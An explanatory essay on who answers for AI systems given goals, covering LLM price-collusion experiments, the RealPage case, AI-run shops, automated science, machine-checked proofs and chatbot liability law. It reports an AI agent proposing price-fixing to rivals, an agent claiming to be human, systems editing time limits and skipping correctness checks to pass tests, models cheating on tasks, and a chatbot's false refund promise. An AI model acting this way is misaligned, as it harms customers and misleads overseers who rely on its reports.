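In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had a copy of GPT-4 set prices for each of two simulated firms. Each round, each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The researchers instructed it to make maximising the user's long-run profit its top priority, and did not mention cooperation or price wars. The two copies had no contact except through their prices.

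The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One version added that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other added a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. If prices were set once an hour, 300 rounds would take less than two weeks. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

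To find out why, Fish and colleagues examined the models' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. They then went back to early rounds of the experiment and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised its prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by about as much. So the written plans affect prices, but avoiding price wars seems to be only part of the explanation.

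The person who types such an instruction may be honest. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. Several merchants could each ask that question, believe the answer and still end up overcharging their customers. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, has said that firms must understand their pricing technology and that "'The model did it' is not compliance". That makes the firm responsible for explaining what its technology does, but a merchant who sincerely asked for profit may have little explanation to give.

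The developer's technical choices can matter as much as the owner's goal. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Models that were given the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Other models received only a summary and, every 25 rounds, set the probabilities that a simple program used to draw prices. When two of these competed, their prices fell towards cost. A developer might well choose the second design just to save money on model calls, without realising that it would affect what customers pay. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators who audit a pricing agent must look beyond its instructions and underlying model.

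### AI agents that run shops

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether a language model can run a simulated vending machine over a long period, which involves more than setting prices. Each task is easy by itself, but early models often did worse as time went on.

In February 2026 Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported that a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, had proposed common prices to rival agents. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". The models in Fish and colleagues' experiment could not have made such a proposal because they had no way to send messages. Competition law has long targeted offers to fix prices, and a manager who made one could face prosecution. The customers in this test were simulated, but the owner of a real shop could discover that an agent had made such an offer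 in the shop's name and left a written record of it.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, called Claudius, run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, included "Your task is to generate profits". Claudius could search the web, chat with customers and set prices. It lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius also claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

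Customers influenced the price of a tungsten cube more than the goal of making a profit did. The Decoder, reporting on the project's second phase, notes that AI agents without strict guidelines often act too friendly and lack business sense. With newer models, better tools and shops in New York and London, the project did make a profit, though the agents still made legal errors and customers could still manipulate them. Anthropic covered the losses and published the mistakes. Accountability was easy to make clear because one company had built the model, owned the shop and employed many of the customers.

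Larger businesses remain difficult for machines to run. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent manages 20 simulated vending machines in places such as factories and campuses, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. An owner who replaces such rules with an agent told to make a profit may therefore lose money as well as control.

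### Is the harm overstated?

Most experiments on collusion use two nearly identical sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ or there are more than two. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and made a seller "patient" by telling it to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
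|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One model with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers reduced the overcharge considerably, and with five sellers it almost vanished. Model size was an exception, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, which kept prices up.

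Other research partly supports the critics. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude, and it warns against treating every high price as collusion. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs in every combination. With one method excluded, 20 of the 21 pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds.

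Experiments with two matched sellers probably exaggerate the danger in a busy market with varied software. They are a better guide to markets with few sellers, and a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues provides some evidence from one such market. It found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Prices did not rise where a station had no local competitors to coordinate with.

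The critics also assume that competitors will use different software. This may stop being true if one supplier comes to dominate, as happened with software for setting rents in the United States.

### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords each day. Courthouse News reports that, according to the Justice Department, the software shared information between landlords to produce these recommendations and encouraged landlords to cut benefits for renters. A landlord who followed the advice could be using confidential data from the building across the street without speaking to its owner. ProPublica investigated the software in 2022. The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later sued six large landlords.

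High rents alone would not show that the software coordinated rents, because it might only help landlords notice sooner how much tenants will pay. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) try to separate the two effects using data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They compare buildings that used pricing software with similar buildings that did not, and areas where the software was common with areas where it was rare.

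| | If the software only responds faster | If it coordinates rents | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users compared with non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Rents at least as high, emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings |
| Users compared with non-users in a recovery | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Rents at least as high, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
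| Users in areas where more buildings have the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

The recession is a useful test for responsiveness because the two explanations predict opposite results. Users of the software cut rents faster than other landlords, a benefit to tenants that a ban on such software would remove. But faster responses cannot explain why buildings had higher rents and more empty flats in areas where the same software was common, although rising costs in those areas might.

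To deal with that possibility, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities chose between buildings, then calculated what rents would be if landlords maximised their own profits or their joint profits. For landlords who used the same software, the assumption of joint profit maximisation fitted the data better. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of RealPage's program and users of its main rival, which suggests that the shared software mattered, rather than a general habit among landlords. RealPage bought the rival in December 2017, after which over 95% of the landlords who used pricing software were its customers. The test was inconclusive for the combined group.

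Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent in 4.2 million homes. That comes to $25 × 12 × 4.2 million = $1.26 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion they give. They did not have access to the algorithms, so they cannot say how the coordination arose. They take no position on whether it was legal.

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information to set rents (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). According to ProPublica, it must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align prices between competitors, accept a court-appointed monitor, and help prosecutors in their case against landlords. It pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026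 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The deal settles only the federal government's claims, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was still active.

Greystar, a landlord that manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and the judge approved its separate settlement with the federal government in March 2026. LivCor, another landlord, also settled with nine states for $7 million, and the judge approved that deal in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). These are small sums. Greystar's $7 million is less than $9 for each unit it manages across all states, or about ten days of the estimated $25 a month.

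RealPage designed the calculation, the software produced a figure for each rent, and a landlord accepted it. The settlements do not establish which of them, if any, broke the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that RealPage consented to it without a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law. So no court in this case has decided whether landlords who take advice from the same program have made an agreement.

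The RealPage settlement also leaves open what happens when programs reach high prices using public information. It restricts some of the software's features and the data it can use, which should help, since Keppo and colleagues found a much smaller overcharge when one seller had less data than the other. But the language models in Fish and colleagues' experiment needed only each other's prices, which any customer could see. If landlords' AI agents learned from advertised rents not to undercut one another, a ban on confidential data would not stop them.

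### Hotels in Britain

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been investigating a similar arrangement between hotels since 24 February 2026, according to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026). It is investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, a data tool owned by CoStar, which is also under investigation. The CMA planned to gather information until August. When the law firm Osborne Clarke described the case, the CMA had not yet decided whether there was enough evidence to make a formal accusation.

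When it announced the inquiry, the CMA acknowledged that data tools and algorithms can intensify competition, lower costs and help prices adjust to demand. Its early March blog post on algorithms, AI and collusion also mentioned such benefits, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

The suspected offence is sharing information, which people at the companies would have arranged. If the CMA finds that they broke the law, they will be held responsible for arranging it, whether or not anyone at the hotels chose the room prices.

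## Machines told to make discoveries

A discovery is harder to measure than a shop's profit, because nobody knows in advance what it will look like. Researchers who want a machine to make one have to pick something the machine can recognise, which usually takes one of these forms.

| Research aim | Example | What the machine chooses | What the aim may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property to maximise | How tightly a protein grips a target molecule | Which proteins to design and test | Whether a patient could tolerate the protein |
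| A benchmark score | A program's accuracy on a fixed test | Methods, settings, which runs to report | Whether the program works on other data |
| A theorem to prove | Fermat's Last Theorem | Intermediate results and the line of argument | Whether anyone can understand the proof |

Suppose a chemical company wants a coating that protects steel from rust. It tells an AI system with a robotic laboratory to minimise the weight that coated plates lose during a week in salt water. The system then decides which compounds might work (the hypotheses), how thickly to apply them (the experiments), and which plates to exclude from the results because something went wrong with them (the analysis). If it also writes the report, it chooses which results the company sees. The week in salt water is a proxy for 20 years on a bridge, and the test doesn't measure what the coating might do to the river underneath.

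The machine may also answer a different question from the one it was given. In 2026 an Anthropic employee told Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed but produced a result on a related problem that nobody had asked for. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

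### From Adam to the laboratories of 2026

People often describe Adam, a "robot scientist" that Ross King and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2009, as the first machine to discover something new by itself. Adam studied baker's yeast at Aberystwyth University in Wales. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes produce the enzymes that drive them. Adam used a computer model of yeast's chemistry and databases of genes from other organisms to guess which genes were responsible. It then picked yeast strains that lacked one of those genes, had its robots grow them with different nutrients, and tested whether their growth differed by more than chance would explain.

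Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. King's team checked some of the results by hand. The team had supplied the model, the databases and the kind of question to ask. Adam could therefore propose that a particular gene produced a particular enzyme, but not that the model was wrong or that another question was more interesting.

Researchers gave later systems more of the decisions. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, used language models to propose ideas in machine learning, write the code, run the experiments and write the papers, for about $15 per paper. It also reviewed the papers. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

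By 2026 language models were also directing physical laboratories. In February, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Robots tested them, and the best cut the cost of making the protein by about 40%. People chose the protein and the cost target, and the model chose the mixtures. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude designed proteins that attach to a chosen molecule and could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. In theoretical physics, Claude solved two open problems about black holes, according to Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026).

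### Results on demand

Scientists often call a result significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Suppose the chemical company rewards its system for finding a coating that works at this level, and that none of the coatings does anything. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the system runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false discovery is

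1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If there is no real effect to find and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 5 independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one false discovery, and 100 have a chance of over 99%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so 20 of them would usually be less likely to produce a false discovery than 20 independent tests, but a machine can try thousands in an afternoon.

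The standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. At a threshold of 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25%, testing the 20 useless coatings would produce a false discovery only about 5% of the time. But readers can apply this remedy only if they know how many tests there were. King's team reported all 20 of Adam's hypotheses, so readers can calculate that about one (20 × 0.05) would have been confirmed by chance at the 5% level, which makes 12 confirmed hypotheses impressive. A system rewarded for reporting a discovery has an incentive to leave out the 19 tests that failed.

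Human scientists do this too. In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn calculated that four common liberties, such as collecting more data after a disappointing result, could together raise the rate of false discoveries from 5% to 61%. A machine can take the same liberties much faster, and people may not know how many it took.

In 2025 Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah looked for faults of this kind in two openly available AI research systems. They designed experiments to detect four faults:

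- choosing easy or unsuitable benchmarks
- letting test data leak into training
- misusing the measure of success
- running several versions and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

They found several of these faults, which people who read only the finished papers could easily have missed. An auditor with the code and the full record of the work detected them far more reliably, which suggests that journals should ask for those records whenever a machine did the analysis.

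Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested The AI Scientist the same year and found cruder problems. About two in five of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and it presented well-known techniques as new. Better models have since made such errors less common, but they won't necessarily reduce selective reporting, because a more capable system can also find more ways to produce a result that its grader will accept. In the coding tests of autumn 2026, some models cheated on impossible tasks and others never did, which suggests that training affects this behavior more than ability does.

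Even a measure as simple as speed can mislead. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that it said could rewrite programs for graphics chips to run 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that one of the rewritten programs ran about three times slower than the original. The system had discovered a flaw in the test that let it skip the check for correct answers in some cases, and Sakana apologised. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude a similar aim, and in under four weeks Claude made more than 30 biology models run about four times faster on average. Anthropic released the code, so anyone can compare the new versions with the old.

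### The dispute over the A-Lab

The best-known dispute over a machine's discoveries concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made, in 17 days, 41 of 58 new inorganic compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published research, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software then compared each product's X-ray pattern with that expected for the target compound. If the target made up less than half of the sample, the system tried another recipe.

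Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds. The calculations gave each kind of metal atom its own place in the crystal, but in many real compounds two metals share the same places at random. The ordered and disordered arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns. The analysis software could not reliably distinguish them, so it reported known, disordered compounds as new, ordered ones.

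Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that its aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a human could have analysed the samples better. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did make most of what they attempted without help, but a weaker defence of the word "novel" in the paper's title. The system used a match with an expected pattern as a proxy for a new material, and its goal required no further checks once the software reported a match. The researchers could have checked further themselves, so this was not a responsibility gap.

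### When a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, a machine can check the result itself instead of a proxy for it. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A system that submits 20 wrong proofs gets 20 rejections, so repeated attempts do no harm, and rewarding the system for passing the check rewards only correct proofs.

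This lets people hand over a great deal of work. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude could translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Each theorem was a sub-goal, and there were far too many for Peng to approve individually.

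The check guarantees only the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, so if that person states the wrong theorem, a machine may still prove it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that judging the statement often takes a human expert.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *t*, about one number in every ln *t* is prime. Adding up these odds gives an estimate, li(*x*), of how many primes there are up to *x*. If *P*(*x*) is the true number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

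|*P*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / 8π for every *x* ≥ 2,657.

There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, and the hypothesis allows an error of up to about 550.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had planned to work on the problem since he was a student, so a person chose it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the work from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that the proof built on, to 16 November.

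A person chose the goal and the early direction, but Claude chose many of the decisive steps. Alpöge saw how two ideas might combine in a simpler setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". For example, Claude suggested handling a sum of length *X* by linking √*X* copies of a construction called a theta lift, so a sum over a million numbers would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

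The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second, eight hours a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on the Lean community blog, explains that the community checked the proof in one day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the proof, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

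*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another complete check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo with the help of Claude Code. Although the proof being checked was Claude's, Claude only operated the checking programs. The scripts are public, and anyone can run them without Claude.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three companies' AI systems, that still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove. Alpöge released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and intends to study and explain it. Mathematicians are normally expected to understand a proof before they release it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes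 the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Alpöge has accepted responsibility by name, and the checkers verified the proof better than any author could, but Alpöge may not yet be able to explain why a particular step works.

### A paper signed by Claude

On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a line or plane that the operator maps into itself, as a spinning globe does with its axis. Every operator on a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one has an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether this was also true in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles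 but can have infinitely many dimensions. Claude proved that it is not true, by constructing an operator with no invariant subspace.

Claude's operator is the limit of a series of simpler ones, each built from a rule in finitely many dimensions that sends every point to zero if applied often enough. The proof assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal research model found the argument on 14 November. Nine days earlier, the model had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a less ambitious problem, and it adapted the way the construction's blocks fit together. Anthropic's researchers then read the argument, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation.

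The exact wording of this problem matters. It must exclude the zero point and the whole space, which are always invariant and would make the question trivial. It must also require the subspace to be closed, which means that the subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its own points. Without that requirement, the answer changes, because every operator then has an invariant subspace. Applying an operator *T* repeatedly to any point *x* other than zero gives *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on. The finite combinations of these points always form an invariant subspace that is smaller than the whole space, though it may not be closed.

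Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. The two versions differ slightly, including by a factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself therefore went through the Lean statement piece by piece in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). It confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces, then ran the proof through three checkers, all of which accepted it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also written a step-by-step explanation for human readers, which is much easier to do for a five-page argument than for one of 17 million lines.

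Mathematicians have had less success with this problem. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Others found a gap within days, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the proof. In 2023 Per Enflo posted another proof of the same claim. Mathematicians had not accepted it three years later, and Claude's result now contradicts it.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Invariant subspace problem |
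|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge, from a famous list | A model at Anthropic worked on a problem that mathematicians had posed decades earlier |
| Finding the argument | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude | Claude, partly by adapting an OpenAI construction |
| Checking it | Lean, other checkers and dozens of people who ran them | Anthropic's researchers, Lean, other checkers and Go Check Yourself |
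| Answering for it | Alpöge | Anthropic, as a company |

### Why journals do not accept a machine as an author

Many journals would refuse the signature on the invariant subspace paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must:

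- contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to its data and their analysis
- draft the work or review it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for all of it, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy.

Claude did the kind of work that the first two conditions describe. The ICMJE, which expanded its guidance in January 2026, excludes chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also tells authors not to cite an AI as an author. Springer Nature's policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives much the same reason, that authorship carries accountability, which "cannot be effectively applied" to language models. The publisher's *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* repeats the exclusion. Neither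 organisation bases the rule on how much the machine contributed. If machines could one day be accountable, as some people think, the reason for the rule would disappear.

The ICMJE's conditions can leave a paper with no author when a machine does nearly everything. Raising money for a study or providing general supervision does not make someone an author. If a manager only picks a famous problem and pays for the computing, the machine fails the fourth condition and the manager may well fail the first. The ICMJE would still hold people responsible for submitting the paper. A simple solution would be to name a guarantor, someone who answers for the paper without claiming to have written it. Some medical journals already ask authors to name one of themselves as guarantor.

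*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes crediting people for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility, and subtracting anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Alpöge would do fairly well under this rule. But the rule is hard to apply because the tools improve so quickly. A proof that took a student two years might lose most of its credit because of a model released the week before the student submits it.

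Any such rule depends on knowing what the machine did. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share had risen from 4% in April, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The true figures are probably higher, since people may not mention their AI use. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure, and it opens with an example that lists the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol helped with for the essay itself.

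Someone also has to answer for a result. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, some with incomplete citations or unclear proofs. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a community project that invites mathematicians to annotate and revise the results. Volunteers are doing part of what authors normally do, while OpenAI gets the credit for the theorems. Torres also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to fund a $15 million programme that will, among other things, develop standards for evaluating AI in mathematics. Mathematicians need the money and the access to models, but it would be better if the companies had no say in the standards.

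### Discoveries that people decide to withhold

Cryptographers learn whether a cipher is safe by trying to break it, so a successful attack counts as a discovery. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep the details secret. Anyone could check the HAWK attack in a few hours by running it against a weaker version of the scheme.

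The next discoveries were more dangerous. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

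People made these decisions, and the models' goals did not determine them. Researchers had chosen to test the models on cryptography, partly to give defenders time to act, and the companies chose what to withhold. But very few people took part. When a mathematician publishes a flaw in a cipher, thousands of others can judge how serious it is. Here two companies and some officials made that judgment, and everyone else has to rely on it.

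The case for secrecy is strong. A full description would help criminals and hostile governments immediately, whereas banks and hospitals may need years to replace their cryptography. But secrecy may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Their advice to switch quickly to the new standards would be sound even if someone else had already found the same flaws.

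The secrecy also left people unsure how much danger the flaws posed. On 2 December three federal bodies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Owners of bitcoin still do not know whether the flaws affect the mathematics behind its signatures.

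Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They set that date knowing exactly what the weaknesses are. A bank has to decide how much to spend, and how fast, without knowing whether its own systems are affected. The companies have not said when they will publish the details.

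## Whom the law can hold to account

Anthropic and OpenAI could decide for themselves how much to tell banks about the weaknesses. Once a machine has harmed someone, a court can demand more, but only under a legal rule that connects the harm to a person or a company. Some of these rules depend only on what happened, while others depend on what somebody knew or intended.

Suppose the heater shop puts an AI agent on its website to answer questions, and the owner gives it the goal of raising sales. The agent's instructions include the shop's policy that customers cannot return an opened heater. A customer isn't sure that a $40 heater will warm her living room. The agent tells her that she can try it for 30 days and get her money back. She buys it, the room stays cold, and the shop refuses a refund. The owner never told the agent to lie, but the agent's false promise persuaded her to buy the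 heater.

The rules differ between countries, but the main possibilities look roughly like this.

| Kind of case | Who could be liable | What someone must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The shop | The promise was part of the deal, and the shop broke it | The customer probably wins |
| Negligence | The shop, less easily the developer | A duty of care, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss | Depends on how careful the shop was |
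| Product liability | The developer, as maker of the software | A defect, harm of a kind the law covers, and a link between them | Fails, because she lost only money |
| Consumer protection | The shop, perhaps the developer | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them | A regulator probably wins |
| Fraud | Anyone who knew of the lie and meant to deceive | Knowledge and intent | Fails, unless the owner knew |

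### Promises that bind the shop

Contract law judges a promise largely by how it looks to the other side. If a shop uses an agent to answer questions about refunds, a customer can reasonably take the answers as the shop's own. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or dishonest, so her claim could succeed even if the shop had tested the agent for months. She cannot sue the developer under the contract, because the developer had no part in the sale.

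PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to ask whether the business that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. That is harder to answer when the agent was given a goal rather than a rule. For example, a shop owner might authorise an agent to raise sales, but not to offer refunds. However, a human shop assistant who promised refunds would also have exceeded the owner's instructions, and courts often hold a business to what its customers could reasonably believe.

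That protection has limits. In December 2023 a user got a California car dealer's chatbot to "agree" to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, which nobody could reasonably have taken for a real offer. The heater shop might also cite written terms that rule out refunds, although consumer law in many places restricts such terms.

### The Air Canada decision

The best-known decision about a chatbot's false promise relied on negligence instead. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but Air Canada did not accept applications after the journey. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus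 interest and fees.

Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The airline made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- This caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Another page of the site stated the airline's policy correctly, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust that page more than the chatbot.

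The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, without considering how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. A more careful seller would want a court to examine its building and testing. American judges sometimes use a test from a 1947 decision by Judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

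Suppose the heater shop's agent has 50,000 conversations a year and makes a false refund promise in one out of 500. Those 100 promises, at $40 each, are worth $4,000 to customers. A second program that compares each promise with the shop's policy would catch 90% of them and prevent $3,600 of harm. If the program costs $1,500 a year, the shop is careless not to use it. If it costs $10,000, the shop can skip it without being negligent, and the misled customers lose their negligence claims, though they could still rely on the contract.

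Courts may not give *Moffatt* much weight. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision a milestone, but one that extends existing law on pre-programmed tools only incrementally. Air Canada also defended itself poorly by relying on contract terms that it never gave to the tribunal, so another company might do better with the same argument.

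It took Moffatt 15 months to get the money, and few people would do that for $40. If one misled customer in 100 pursues a claim, each false promise costs the shop $40 ÷ 100 = $0.40 on average. The shop paid $20 for the heater, so the lie brings in $20 of profit if the customer would not have bought the heater without it. An agent that maximised profit would therefore keep lying even if it accounted for the shop's liability.

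### Blaming the machine in California

California has banned the defence that the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to a shop that uses the AI as well as to its developer. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

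The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban does not make anyone liable by itself, so the heater customer would still have to prove negligence or another claim. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault.

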